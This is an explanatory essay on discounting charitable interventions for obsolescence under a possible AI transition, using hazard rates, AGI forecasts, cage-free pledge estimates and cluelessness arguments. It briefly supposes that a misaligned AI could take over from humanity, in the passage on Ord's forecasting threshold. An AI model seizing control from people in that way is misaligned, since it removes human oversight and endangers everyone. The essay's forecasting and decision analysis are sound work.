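# Valuing near-term interventions when their long-run effects are unpredictable: discounting, robustness and flexible capacity

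## The decision and the ideas it needs

Most spending on good causes produces its benefits over years. If a charity wins a promise from a company, or a government passes a law, anyone estimating what the spending is worth has to guess how long the promise or law will keep working. The guess is much harder for people who expect a *transition*, a technological change, possibly gradual, that is large enough that present assumptions about how the world works stop holding. Many who write about the problem have transformative AI in mind, which *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon* defines as AI so broadly skilled that its use would drastically alter global economic, political and social structures. But the same difficulty faces anyone who must commit money or staff today, expects the world to change, and cannot forecast what the commitment will do afterwards.

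### Three options for one budget

In an invented case, a funder can pay for one of three options that cost the same. A *fast reform* yields 100 units of benefit a year from year 1. A *slow programme* yields 300 units a year, but only from year 12. A *flexible team* will pick its project later. A unit is whatever the funder cares about, say a year of better life for some number of people or animals.

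An intervention's *lever* is the mechanism through which it has its effect. The fast reform's lever might be a company's pledge, and the slow programme's might be a law that takes eleven years to draft, pass and bring into force. Both interventions produce benefits for as long as their levers work. If the levers never fail, the slow programme overtakes the fast reform in year 17 (1,800 units in total against 1,700) and gains another 200 on it every year after that. If both levers fail at the end of year 10, the fast reform has produced 1,000 units and the slow programme none. The funder can't calculate a total for the flexible team by adding up yearly units, because nobody yet knows what the team will do.

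The funder expects a transition but cannot predict when it will happen or what will follow. So the benefits fall into *pre-transition effects*, which the funder can at least try to estimate, and *post-transition effects*, which it has no obvious way to estimate.

### Expected value and two reasons to discount

People who compare uncertain options usually start from *expected value*. They multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add the results. If the slow programme's law has a one-in-four chance of still working in year 12, its expected benefit in that year is 0.25 × 300, or 75 units.

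That probability normally falls with time. The *hazard rate* is the chance per year that a working lever stops working. The *survival curve*, S(t), gives the probability that the lever still works in future year t. If b(t) is the benefit in year t when the lever works, the expected benefit that year is b(t) × S(t), and the expected value of the whole stream of benefits is the sum of those products.

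Multiplying by S(t) discounts for obsolescence. The calculation looks the same as when some economists discount later welfare merely because it is later, but the reason is different. A funder who discounts for obsolescence can hold that an animal's pain in year 12 matters exactly as much as the same pain in year 1, and doubt only that the law will still be there to prevent it. A discount for obsolescence should therefore differ between levers and shrink when good evidence of durability turns up, whereas a discount on later welfare would apply at one rate to everything, including a benefit that was certain to arrive.

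### What Vaintrob and West recommend

In *A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare* (July 2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Ben West gave a direct answer to a funder in this position. They were replying to Anima International, an animal charity that had asked for advice on how transformative AI should affect animal advocates' work.

Vaintrob and West first sort interventions by the era they target. Some are meant for the more or less normal world and must pay off before the transition, while others are meant for the world after it. The two think little will be as it is today by about 2035, though they allow that AI progress may stall. Work for the normal era is partly a bet that AI arrives late or changes little, but AI might stall because a nuclear war has derailed science, and perhaps animal advocacy too. Work for the transformed era may have no effect, do harm, or address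 a problem that would have gone away anyway.

For ordinary interventions, they recommend a steep discount over time, because there is no obvious reason to expect most methods that work now to keep working later. They sketch a survival curve to show how steep this discount should be. They also offer a rule they call very simplistic, which assigns zero value to any work that takes more than ten years to produce benefits, including the slow programme.

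They set post-transition effects at about zero unless there is a specific reason to think the intervention is robust. A *robust intervention* is one with specific reasons to expect good effects in many possible worlds and no equally strong reasons to expect bad ones. For example, someone who believes that McDonald's will honour a cage-free egg pledge for ten years should count ten years of averted suffering and no more, since a radically transformed economy may have no McDonald's or no eggs. The exceptions they most want researchers to look for involve *lock-in*, in which a decision or state becomes very hard to reverse and so persists. An example would be a law that keeps animal farming going after demand has vanished.

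They also favour investing in *flexible capacity*, meaning money, people, knowledge and relationships that their holders can use for different purposes once they know more. The flexible team is one such investment.

Vaintrob and West set aside about two days for the review and probably spent closer to three. Both mostly think about AI and do not work on animal welfare. They describe the result as research notes and hold its conclusions tentatively. They feel fairly strongly that some discount for obsolescence, even a crude one, is worth applying, but they are unsure how much it would change anyone's priorities. They found few promising projects aimed at the period after the transition and did not recommend putting substantial sums into such work.

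A later post, *the future will be weirder than that*, supports Vaintrob and West's advice to watch for lock-ins and do exploratory research. It holds that either AI progress slows down or superintelligent AI makes the future radically strange, with no plausible middle case in which transformative AI arrives and factory farming persists. Vaintrob and West had left that middle case open. A world in which AI is a very big deal, but more like the internet than like the end of all present institutions, might offer strong ways to influence the future and still be predictable enough to plan for. They were unsure how likely such a world is. A funder who gives it a high probability has much less reason to dismiss the slow programme.

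### Three claims that can come apart

The advice contains at least three claims: ways of influencing outcomes stop working, unknown effects should be given no weight, and capacity remains useful. Evidence for one of these claims gives little support to the others.

The claim that levers break is about durability, so both the record of past pledges and laws and forecasts of AI are relevant to it. In the discussion under their post, the claim about McDonald's is only that nobody should assume by default that a commitment will keep its value, which is weaker than predicting that the company will drop it. A funder could accept this and still prefer the slow programme if the law seemed likely enough to last well beyond year 17.

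Even if the transition makes the slow programme's law irrelevant, the programme's unknown effects may still matter. The campaign for the law will still have changed who went into politics and what the public takes for granted, and some of those changes may last beyond the transition. To count these effects as zero, the funder needs an argument that doesn't rest on how long laws last, either that the good and bad possibilities balance or that it is reasonable to leave out effects one cannot assess.

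Capacity also has to last to be useful, and the same transition threatens it. *the future will be weirder than that* argues that nobody will need campaigners or policy experts once an AI is better at both jobs. The post also doubts that present property rights would survive, and if they do not, money in the bank is a poor reserve. So the argument that the world will change beyond recognition, taken far enough, counts against the flexible team as well as the slow programme.

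To be consistent, a funder who sets unknown post-transition effects at zero also needs a specific reason to treat the team differently, because what the team would do after the transition is at least as unknown today as the law's effects then. The natural reason is that the team will choose later, with better information. *Quasi-option value* is economists' term for the extra value of keeping a choice open that comes from learning before choosing. The team has this value only if it can learn something that would change its choice and still has the means and time to act on it.

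### Simple and complex cluelessness

The argument over unknown effects is much older than the worry about AI. *Cluelessness* means having no justified view on whether an act's total consequences are better or worse than those of the alternatives. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman turned it into an objection to consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* sets out his argument. Many acts affect which people come to exist, which has further effects with no limit we can trace. The foreseeable consequences of such an act are therefore a tiny part of its actual ones. If rightness depends on actual consequences, hardly anyone can tell whether these acts are right, including Hitler's decision to begin the Holocaust. But we can tell that this decision was wrong, so Lenman concludes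 that consequentialism is false.

Hilary Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, accepts much of this about actual consequences. Someone who stops to help an old woman across the road delays other people by a few seconds, which is enough to change which child some couple conceives, and therefore everything that child goes on to do. We cannot count on such effects to cancel out. In a random walk, where each step goes forward or back with equal chance, the expected distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps, and Greaves expects the effects of an act to accumulate in a similar way. The effects do cancel out in expected value, however. For every story in which helping the woman leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which walking past her does. Both stories deserve the same probability, so together they add nothing to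 the difference in expected value between helping and walking on. Greaves calls such cases simple, and she thinks they pose no problem for anyone who chooses by expected value.

Her argument needs a principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to possibilities when the evidence favours none of them. Lenman rejects the principle, and in its unrestricted form it does produce contradictions. Suppose we know only that a book's cover has a single colour. The principle gives a probability of one half that the cover is red if the options are "red" and "not red", but a much smaller probability if the options are a list of colours. Greaves replies that some restricted version must be true, because ordinary reasoning about coins and the statistics behind medical trials both depend on one. Mason (2004) had already argued in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* that practical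 rationality requires the principle, even though we cannot defend it independently.

In cases of complex cluelessness, we have some reasons to think that the unforeseeable consequences of an act would tend to be substantially better than those of the alternative, and other reasons to think that they would tend to be substantially worse, and it is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other. Greaves's example is a charity that hands out bednets against malaria. The standard estimate counts the deaths it averts among children under five. But saving children also affects the size of the population, and outside money for health care may weaken the pressure on governments to provide their own. There are serious arguments on both sides about whether such effects are good overall. These arguments are not symmetric, so no principle of indifference justifies treating them as evenly balanced.

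Greaves explores the idea that a person in this situation should work with a set of probability functions instead of a single one. Each function gives its own expected value, and together these form an *imprecise expected value*, a range we use when the evidence does not single out one number. When some functions favour the bednets and others favour keeping the money, there is no agreed ranking. Greaves is tentative about how serious this problem is. Choosing a degree course or deciding whether to have children has the same structure, and most people manage those choices without paralysis. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, a later discussion note, argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a worse problem than Greaves believes.

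The funder also faces what policy analysts call *deep uncertainty*, in which the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. A more severe form of ignorance is *unawareness*, which means not having conceived of some possible outcomes, or conceiving of them too coarsely to evaluate them. A funder who tries to imagine an economy run by machines is probably unaware, in this sense, of most of it.

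If the funder's cluelessness about the world after the transition is simple, the funder should assign the unknown effects an expected value of zero. Vaintrob and West come close to saying this when they write that the effects of most interventions could about as easily be negative. The slow programme looks more like the bednets. Its law might set a precedent that later authorities extend to new kinds of beings, but it might also entrench a practice that would otherwise have died out. These mechanisms differ, and so does the evidence for them, so symmetry does not justify an expected value of zero. The funder may still decide on pre-transition effects alone, but that needs a separate defence. It is a case of *bracketing*, which means basing a choice on the effects one can evaluate and setting aside those about which one is clueless.

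## Estimating how long the effects will last

The funder needs a survival curve for each lever before comparing the fast reform with the slow programme. Some levers fail through ordinary decay, as when a company lets a deadline slip or a new government repeals a law. Others might have lasted for decades but stop mattering because the transition eliminates the company, the government or the problem. Ordinary decay can be estimated from the historical record, which is fairly good for laws, but for the transition there are only forecasts, which differ by decades.

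### Turning a yearly hazard into a curve

The simplest curve has the same hazard rate, h, in every year. A working lever is then equally likely to fail in any short interval, however old it is, and the probability that it still works after t years is

S(t) = exp(−ht)

The median life is the time at which S(t) reaches one half. It equals ln 2 / h, or about 0.69 divided by the hazard, so a hazard of 5% a year gives a median life of about 14 years. The average life is 1/h, or 20 years in this case. It is longer than the median because a minority of levers last very long. People who quote a lifetime for a reform do not always say which they mean.

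If ordinary decay and the transition act independently, a lever has to escape both, so we multiply the two curves. Write h₁ for the hazard of ordinary decay and h₂ for the hazard of the transition:

S(t) = exp(−h₁t) × exp(−h₂t) = exp(−(h₁ + h₂)t)

The hazard rates add together. Suppose ordinary decay runs at 2% a year and the transition at 6%. Ordinary decay alone would give the effects a median life of 35 years, but the two together give less than nine. Halving ordinary decay to 1% would add only about a year. A funder with these beliefs would therefore learn more from an hour spent refining the 6% estimate than the 2% one.

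In this formula, h is a continuous rate. Some analysts instead apply the hazard once a year, so that a 10% hazard leaves 0.9 to the power t after t years. The two methods give similar results, with medians of 6.9 years for the continuous rate and 6.6 years for the annual one at 10%.

The two hazards can start at different times. Nobody can repeal the slow programme's law before it passes, so ordinary decay begins only in year 12. The transition could come at any time from today, so the programme faces eleven years of that risk before the law takes effect.

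### How long laws and health gains last in normal times

Zach Freitas-Groff, an economist then at Stanford, measured how long American state policies last by tracking more than 800 that voters decided in close referendums since 1900 (the abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy*, 2023). He used a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just above a threshold with cases just below it. Proposals that win 50.5% of the vote should be much like those that win 49.5%, except that they pass. If they are more often in force decades later, passing is the likely reason.

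Passing a referendum raised the chance that the policy was in force 20, 40 or even 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points. After a century, just under 80% of the policies that narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that narrowly failed. If four in five laws survive a century, the average hazard of repeal is little more than 0.2% a year. But a funder who pays to pass a law wants to know how long it makes a difference, and that difference also shrinks when policies that first failed are passed later. The gap between the two groups fell from 100 percentage points to about 40 over the century, an average decline of roughly 0.9% a year. Most of the decline came in the first few decades.

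Land conservation referendums show the catching-up more directly. *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (Gill, Lang and colleagues, 2023) found that municipalities where a conservation referendum narrowly fails later hold about 0.5 more such referendums, and pass about 0.28 more, than municipalities where one narrowly succeeds. The first vote still matters, but estimates that treat a defeat as permanent overstate the value of winning.

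Freitas-Groff noted that charities estimating the value of a policy campaign typically assumed about five years of extra effect, which he thinks is too short by more than an order of magnitude. He found similar persistence in smaller samples of legislation and of referendums outside the United States. He thinks policies last because interest in a question fades after the vote and nobody gets round to reversing the result. Policies that continued to attract attention were less persistent. If so, the funder should be careful about projecting his numbers past a transition, since a society rewriting its institutions may well reopen questions that have been dormant for fifty years. Freitas-Groff also suggested that technology might end the usefulness of such policies sooner than politics would.

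A law can also stay in force while its effect shrinks. Saulius Šimčikas, a researcher whose estimates for Anima International are discussed below, was asked whether Freitas-Groff's data could help him value a ban on fur farming in Poland. He replied that repeal had never been his main worry and that he was much more concerned that production would move to another country.

Randomised trials with long follow-ups measure how long a benefit lasts in the people who received it. In Kenya, Miguel and Kremer studied 75 schools with 32,565 pupils. The schools were phased at random into a deworming programme, so some children got more years of treatment than others. Ten years later, according to *The Case for Mass Treatment of Intestinal Helminths in Endemic Areas*, women who had received more years of treatment as girls were 25% more likely to have attended secondary school, and men who had received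 more as boys worked 17% more hours. A literature review, *The economic consequences of selected maternal and early childhood nutrition interventions*, reports follow-up gains of 12% in hours worked and 20% in earnings.

Researchers still dispute how effective mass deworming is. According to *A positive consequence of the COVID-19 pandemic*, systematic reviews by the Cochrane and Campbell collaborations found no average effect on nutrition or education, while a larger pooled analysis of the same body of trials found a gain in weight. The estimates have since converged on roughly a tenth of a kilogram, and the two sides now differ mainly on whether the margin of error includes zero. Because they disagree about whether there is any effect that could last, the dispute limits how far anyone should generalise from the Kenyan result.

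Even taken at face value, the trial is not enough to estimate a hazard rate, because a single measurement after ten years does not show how the benefit changed over time. It does suggest that a benefit to people's health and schooling can outlast the programme that produced it by a decade, without any company or ministry having to keep a promise. But part of the benefit's value in adulthood came through higher wages, and that part would disappear if a transition made human labour worthless, even though people would keep their schooling.

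### From forecasts of AI to hazards

A funder who expects the transition to come from AI usually starts with a forecast of *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Dividing 0.69 by the number of years until the forecast's median date converts it into a constant annual hazard.

In July 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus showed a median date of October 2032 for the first general AI system on its list of AGI questions. That is six years from October 2026 and implies a hazard of about 12% a year. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a median of 2050 in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), which is 24 years away and implies a hazard of about 3% a year.

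The panel's median date of 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. The unconditional probability of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, which over 24 years implies an annual hazard of about 2%.

Part of the gap between 12% and 2% comes from definitions. The institute asked about AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, which is a high bar. Metaculus also has a question about "weakly general" AI, and its median in the same July list was August 2028. That date gives a hazard of 37% a year when converted in the same way. Someone who picks a forecast without reading the question can therefore be wrong about the hazard by a factor of three because of the definition alone.

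In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord forecasts when AI will be doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over from humanity if it were misaligned. He chose this threshold because plans like the funder's are likely to suffer serious disruption if they mature after it. His median is 2038, which implies a hazard of about 6% a year. He also notes that the average forecast on Metaculus moved from about 50 years away to about 5 within five years. A funder using those forecasts would have raised its estimate of the hazard from 1.4% to 14% a year in that time, so any number taken from a forecast needs regular revision.

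### Why a constant hazard is crude

Ord mainly argues that nobody should hold a narrow view of when transformative AI will come. His own 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. A constant hazard rate with the same median would give an 80% interval of about 2 to 40 years, which excludes most of the long timelines he takes seriously.

His three points, a 10% chance of arrival within 3 years, 50% within 12 and 90% within 100, imply an average hazard of about 3.5% a year for the first 3 years, about 6.5% between years 3 and 12, and under 2% after that. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for expecting AGI early, has a similarly lopsided distribution. His most likely year is 2028 and his median is 2030, but he gives a 10% chance that AGI is more than 25 years away.

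The hazard falls in later years because the forecaster is uncertain about which view of AI is right, not because AI becomes safer or research slows down. Suppose the funder gives equal weight to the 12% hazard implied by Metaculus and the 3% implied by the expert panel. The chance that no AGI has arrived after 30 years is 3% on the first view and 42% on the second, so the average is about 23%. If the funder instead averages the two hazards and uses a single rate of 7%, that chance is 11%, about half as much. Thirty years without AGI would be strong evidence that the slow view was correct. It is therefore better to average the probability curves than the hazard rates, and the difference matters most for interventions whose benefits come late.

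### AGI's arrival does not date the lever's failure

All these conversions assume that the intervention stops working when AGI arrives. It could stop later, or never. Vaintrob and West say that some dockworkers still draw pay under old contracts although machines now do the work. They also ask whether agriculture might change faster or slower than the rest of the economy, and whether some communities might go on much as before, like the Amish today.

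A law that depends on today's political coalitions could also fail earlier. Ord thinks that by 2035, even without transformative AI, increasingly powerful systems may have caused double-digit unemployment, and the politics of AI regulation may be very different.

A small change to the model separates these questions. Let F(t) be the probability that AGI has arrived by year t, L the typical delay in years between its arrival and the disruption of this particular lever, and q the probability that the disruption breaks the lever at all. Then the transition's part of the survival curve is

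S(t) = 1 − q × F(t − L)

If AGI breaks every lever immediately (q = 1, L = 0), the Metaculus median implies a 25% chance that the slow programme's law will still matter in year 12. If the delay is three years and one lever in five survives, the same forecast implies a 48% chance. The chance nearly doubles because of q and L, which no AGI forecast contains and which depend on the lever. A national statute, a supermarket's purchasing policy and a trained veterinarian would not share the same q.

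### The cage-free pledge

Advocates have argued about these numbers in most detail for corporate pledges to stop buying eggs from caged hens. The first question is whether companies keep their pledges. Animal Charity Evaluators' *What is the effect of cage-free corporate outreach on egg-laying hens' welfare* (2023) collects several figures: Šimčikas put the follow-through rate between 48% and 84%, the charity adviser Founders Pledge put it at 60%, and Compassion in World Farming found 63% of companies making progress in 2020. These figures give the chance that a pledge ever takes effect, not a yearly hazard, so they lower the expected effect in every year by the same factor.

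Some pledges are fulfilled, but slowly. Anima International reported in March 2026 that Lidl Poland, the country's second-largest retailer, had gone fully cage-free under a pledge made in 2016. This is one success, reported by the campaigners who won the pledge, but it shows that the full benefit can take close to a decade to arrive.

For the years after that, Šimčikas, in *Cost-effectiveness of Anima International Poland*, draws three lines. The first is the share of a company's eggs that are cage-free if it honours the pledge, which falls over time as companies merge, forget old promises or face pressure to cut costs. The second is the share that would have been cage-free without any campaign, which rises, chiefly because the European Union may ban cages. The third is the probability that pledges still matter at all, given the risks of human extinction, societal collapse, cheap cultured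 meat and unforeseen events. For each year, he subtracts the second line from the first and multiplies the difference by the third. The results add up to 26 years of impact.

The last line gives the median of 37 years. Šimčikas set the yearly chance of irrelevance at 1.5% from 2025 to 2049, 2.5% from 2050 to 2150 and 1% after that. After twenty-five years at 1.5%, the chance of still being relevant is 69%, and a little over twelve more years at 2.5% reduce it to 50%. He based these rates partly on intuition and partly on a Metaculus forecast that about as many chickens would be slaughtered for meat in 2052 as now, but only 12% as many in 2122. When a reader proposed raising the rates to reflect short AI timelines, he agreed that the spreadsheet allowed it and added that he could have adjusted more for the risk of extinction.

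Vaintrob and West replaced this line with a steeper one that has a median of 9 years, though they call it oversimplified and do not strongly endorse it. They describe the model as "10% per year", but a constant 10% gives a median of 6.6 years, so their curve must fall more slowly than that. A constant 7.4% would give a median of 9 years, and three years at Šimčikas's 1.5% followed by 10% a year would give about the same.

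The table shows these curves alongside the two AGI forecasts. It leaves out ordinary decay and assumes that the lever stops working when AGI arrives and that Vaintrob and West's curve has a constant rate.

| Source of the curve | Median life | Still relevant after 12 years | After 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Šimčikas | 37 years | 83% | 69% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, median 2050 | 24 years | 71% | 49% |
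| Vaintrob and West, median of 9 years | 9 years | 40% | 15% |
| A literal 10% a year | 6.6 years | 28% | 7% |
| Metaculus, median October 2032 | 6 years | 25% | 6% |

Vaintrob and West's ten-year cut-off for benefits is a shortcut for people who don't want to draw a curve. Their own curve does not support it, because the median is 9 years and 46% of levers still work in year 10.

Cutting the median to a quarter does not cut the pledge's impact to a quarter either. To check his result, Šimčikas reasons that a typical pledge takes effect in 2025 and that an EU ban might have the same effect from about 2055, so the pledge makes a difference for about 30 years. The chance that pledges stop mattering shortens that period, while the chance that the EU never bans cages lengthens it. Within the 30 years alone, his relevance curve leaves about 24 years of impact and the steeper curve about 12. The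 estimate already excluded most of the distant future because of the expected ban, so accounting for AI reduces it less.

Evaluators disagreed widely about how long effects last even before they considered AI. Šimčikas reckons that Animal Charity Evaluators' estimate for a Turkish cage-free group amounts to 14.3 years of impact, whereas he would have chosen perhaps 40. The charity incubator Ambitious Impact used 8.8 years for similar campaigns in the Middle East. The disagreement is largely about what would have happened without the campaign, so a better forecast of AGI would not settle it.

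### Six scenarios for 2050

In the comments under Vaintrob and West's post, Lewis Bollard questioned why anyone should discount the later effects of a McDonald's cage-free policy to about zero. He sorted the possible worlds of 2050 into six types and argued that the policy would still matter in three of them. He did not think those three were obviously less likely than the others. Michael Dickens replied with rough probabilities.

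| World in 2050 | Does the pledge matter? | Dickens's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No physical humans left | No | 65% |
| 2. Humans remain, but food is completely different | No | 15% |
| 3. Radical change, and people no longer want McDonald's | No | Low |
| 4. Radical change, but McDonald's survives | Yes | Low |
| 5. AGI turns out to be more like the internet | Yes | About zero |
| 6. No AGI | Yes | 15% |

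Dickens's 65% for the first world combines a 50% chance that everyone dies with a 15% chance of something like people living on as uploaded minds. His numbers give the pledge a little over a 15% chance of mattering in 2050. If that chance falls at a constant rate, the pledge's median life is about 9 years, which matches Vaintrob and West's curve almost exactly. If we read Bollard as giving the two halves of his list equal weight, the median is about 25 years. Even Dickens agreed that we should not discount near-term animal welfare work to about zero.

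Dickens and Michael St Jules disagreed mainly about the fourth and fifth worlds. Dickens thinks that AGI means, at the very least, many copies of the best researchers working quickly, and he cannot see how the effect of that could be as small as the internet's. He expects the decade after transformative AI to bring as much change as the past thousand years, at the start of which nothing like McDonald's existed. St Jules objected that after ten years most of the same people would still be alive, with the tastes they grew up with. He thinks values shift mainly because generations replace one another, and that longer lifespans could make old habits last even longer.

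St Jules has a good point about demand, but continued demand for cheap eggs and a surviving McDonald's are not enough to make the pledge valuable in the fourth world. Ben West replied to Bollard that a rise of about 40% in egg prices already gives companies enough of an excuse to abandon their pledges, so robot managers would have little trouble finding one. He added that companies in an economy able to run McDonald's without people would probably soon find something more profitable than battery cages. McDonald's might then keep its pledge without sparing hens any suffering, and whatever replaced the cages could be crueller. St Jules raised a similar problem: if automation makes consumers very rich, they may stop caring about the extra cost of cage-free eggs, in which case the change would have happened without the campaign.

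West conceded that pledges deserve no massive discount in the fifth world. He was more cautious about the sixth, because a nuclear war might be what stopped AI there.

Freitas-Groff pointed out in September 2025 that the first three worlds might arrive, but much later than many people expect. He put the probability that AGI's impact either takes more than ten years or is not that radical at above 50%, which implies a hazard of less than 7% a year. These commenters' estimates range from under 3% to nearly 8%. That range is narrower than the range of AGI forecasts, perhaps because the commenters were asking about a particular lever, but it is still wide enough to reverse a choice between benefits now and benefits in year 12.

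### Conditions that have nothing to do with AI

A plan that pays off in fifteen years depends on more than AI. Its funding has to continue, the country has to stay politically stable, the courts and ministries it relies on have to keep working, and officials have to keep caring about the problem. Each condition may be very likely to hold in any one year, but the chance that they all hold for fifteen years can be much lower, because the yearly probabilities multiply.

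Suppose a plan needs eleven years of preparation and depends on five independent conditions, each with a 98% chance of holding through any given year. The chance that all five hold for all eleven years is 0.98 to the power 55, or 33%. Including the expert panel's 3% annual hazard for AGI lowers this to 24%, and using Metaculus's 12% instead lowers it to 9%. So a funder who thinks AGI is far off still has reason to be wary of long plans. A funder who has already allowed for the other risks should also expect news about AI to change the ranking less than it would for someone who had assumed smooth progress.

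The multiplication probably exaggerates the danger. The conditions are not independent, since a recession that ends the funding may also bring down the government. When failures tend to occur together, the chance that every condition holds is higher than the product of their separate probabilities. Staff can also repair some failures. If a donor withdraws in year 4, they can look for another, and if a minister loses interest, they can wait for the next one. The funder should therefore count only the failures that staff could not recover from in time when estimating a hazard.

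## Calculating the value of effects before the transition

Once the funder has a hazard rate for each lever, it can work out what each option is worth. When the hazard is constant, the sum over the years has a simple form. Suppose a lever yields b units a year, starts after d years and faces a total hazard of h from today. Its expected value is

(b/h) × exp(−hd)

A lever with a hazard of h lasts 1/h years on average, so b/h is the expected benefit of one that starts today. The second factor, exp(−hd), is the probability that nothing stops the lever before it starts. The formula counts no benefits after the lever stops, so if the transition stops the lever, the formula gives the value of pre-transition effects alone. It also treats benefits as a continuous flow, and adding up whole years instead would raise both options' totals by the same few per cent.

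### The order reverses at a hazard of about 10%

If ordinary decay of 2% a year were the only risk, the fast reform (100 units a year from year 1) and the slow programme (300 from year 12) would be worth

fast reform: (100 / 0.02) × exp(−0.02 × 1) = 4,901

slow programme: (300 / 0.02) × exp(−0.02 × 12) = 11,799

Now add a transition hazard of 10% a year, which brings the total to 12%:

fast reform: (100 / 0.12) × exp(−0.12 × 1) = 739

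slow programme: (300 / 0.12) × exp(−0.12 × 12) = 592

Both options lose most of their value, because the average life of a working lever falls from 50 years to about 8. The proportional loss is the same for both, so their order changes only because the slow programme starts 11 years later and has to survive those years first. Its value is 3 × exp(−11h) times the fast reform's, where h is the annual rate of ordinary decay plus the transition hazard. The two are equal when h = ln 3 / 11, or about 10%. With ordinary decay at 2%, the slow programme is worth more until the transition hazard reaches about 8%, which corresponds to a median transition date less than nine years away.

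The AI forecasts discussed earlier fall on both sides of that threshold. The table converts each forecast into a constant hazard and adds 2% for ordinary decay, assuming that the lever stops working as soon as the transition arrives.

| Transition hazard | Basis | Fast reform | Slow programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | No transition | 4,901 | 11,799 |
| 3% | Expert panel, median 2050 | 1,902 | 3,293 |
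| 6% | Ord, median 2038 | 1,154 | 1,436 |
| 7.4% | Median of nine years | 968 | 1,033 |
| 10% | The example above | 739 | 592 |
| 12% | Metaculus, median October 2032 | 621 | 399 |

A funder can accept a steep discount and still choose the slow programme, as the row with a median of nine years shows. But the margin there is only 7%, which is well within the error of any of these inputs.

The calculation applies the 2% rate from today, although ordinary decay of the law begins only in year 12. Before then, the 2% must represent the chance that the campaign itself collapses. If the funder considers the campaign safe and starts ordinary decay only when each lever takes effect, a 10% transition hazard gives 754 units for the fast reform and 753 for the slow programme. The fast reform's lead in the main calculation therefore comes almost entirely from the risk that the campaign fails for reasons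 unrelated to the transition.

### Why the average hazard misleads

Averaging hazards instead of survival curves understates how long a lever may last, and the error is large enough to change the funder's choice. Suppose the transition hazard is equally likely to be 2% or 18%. The average is still 10%, but the values are very different.

| Transition hazard | Fast reform | Slow programme |
|---|---|---|
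| 2% | 2,402 | 4,641 |
| 18% | 409 | 136 |
| Even odds of 2% and 18% | 1,406 | 2,388 |
| 10% for certain | 739 | 592 |

The slow programme leads again by a wide margin. It gains about 4,050 units if the hazard turns out to be 2% instead of 10%, but loses only about 460 if the hazard turns out to be 18%. This is an example of Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex curve's values is higher than its value at the average.

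Economists know the same result from Martin Weitzman's work on uncertain discount rates. The average survival probability for any future year implies a single discount rate for that year. If total hazards of 4% and 20% are equally likely, that rate is 11.7% for a benefit one year away, 8.6% at 12 years, 6.3% at 30 years and 4.7% at 100 years. It keeps falling towards 4% because nearly all of the expected value of distant benefits comes from the low-hazard case.

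*GiveWell misuses discount rates*, an essay from October 2022, makes this criticism of GiveWell, which researches and recommends global health charities. GiveWell discounts later income at a single rate of 4% a year. Its model of deworming has the extra earnings start 8 years after treatment and last for 40, so the result depends heavily on the rate. If the true rate is equally likely to be 2% or 6%, deworming is worth about 12% more than the 4% calculation implies. One reader replied that GiveWell has limited staff time for its models and that extra complexity introduces errors. That is a fair reason to skip a 12% correction, but in the funder's case the correction quadruples the value of the slow programme and reverses the choice.

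The result depends on the hazard being unknown but persistent. If each year independently had an even chance of a 2% or an 18% hazard, the low and high years would mostly average out. The values would then be about 762 for the fast reform and 632 for the slow programme, close to the figures for a known 10% hazard. Disagreement about AI looks more like the persistent case, because if the people who expect a slow transition have understood the technology correctly, they'll probably still be right next year.

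The slow programme has the higher expected value as long as the probability of the 2% hazard is above about 11%. But if the two hazards are equally likely, 97% of the programme's expected value comes from the 2% case, and with an 18% hazard the programme will most likely achieve nothing. A funder with difference-making risk aversion, meaning a reluctance to back work that will probably make no difference, might therefore turn it down.

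### A small chance of continuity

Some animal advocates defend slow projects in a similar way. They argue that few people put the chance that nothing very significant changes within ten years below 10%, and that a slow project with a large enough payoff is worth backing even at 10%. One version of the argument sets the required payoff at five times that of a fast project. But if the fast project is sure to deliver its full payoff, the slow one needs a payoff more than ten times as large. Five times is enough only if the fast project is also expected to lose at least half its value.

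How well the argument works for the funder depends on what the 10% refers to. Suppose there is a 10% chance that no transition ever comes and a 90% chance that one comes before year 12. The slow programme is then worth a tenth of 11,799 units, or about 1,180. The fast reform is worth 829 if the likely transition comes after five years and 1,217 if it comes after ten. The slow programme can therefore be worth more than the fast reform, even with only a 10% chance of paying off and a yearly payoff only three times as large, because without a transition it keeps producing that payoff for decades.

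If the 10% is only the chance that the transition has not arrived by year 12, and the hazard continues afterwards at the same rate of about 19% a year, the slow programme is worth only 111 units, against 382 for the fast reform. Anyone using the argument therefore needs a view on whether the transition never arrives in the remaining 10% of worlds or only arrives later.

### Smooth discounts and hard cut-offs

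The ten-year rule avoids this arithmetic, but it values the slow programme at zero, whereas the programme was worth 592 units under the smooth 12% hazard. The programme's value would still be zero if it yielded 30,000 units a year, because the rule doesn't count payoffs that arrive in year 12.

A cut-off on benefits also counts a benefit in year 10 in full and ignores one in year 11, although at a 12% hazard their chances of arriving are 30% and 27%. Cut-offs can therefore be too generous as well as too harsh. The fast reform would get 1,000 units for its first ten years, more than the 739 it gets for all time under the smooth hazard. People who propose ten years as a rough heuristic accept that a forecast would give a better rate.

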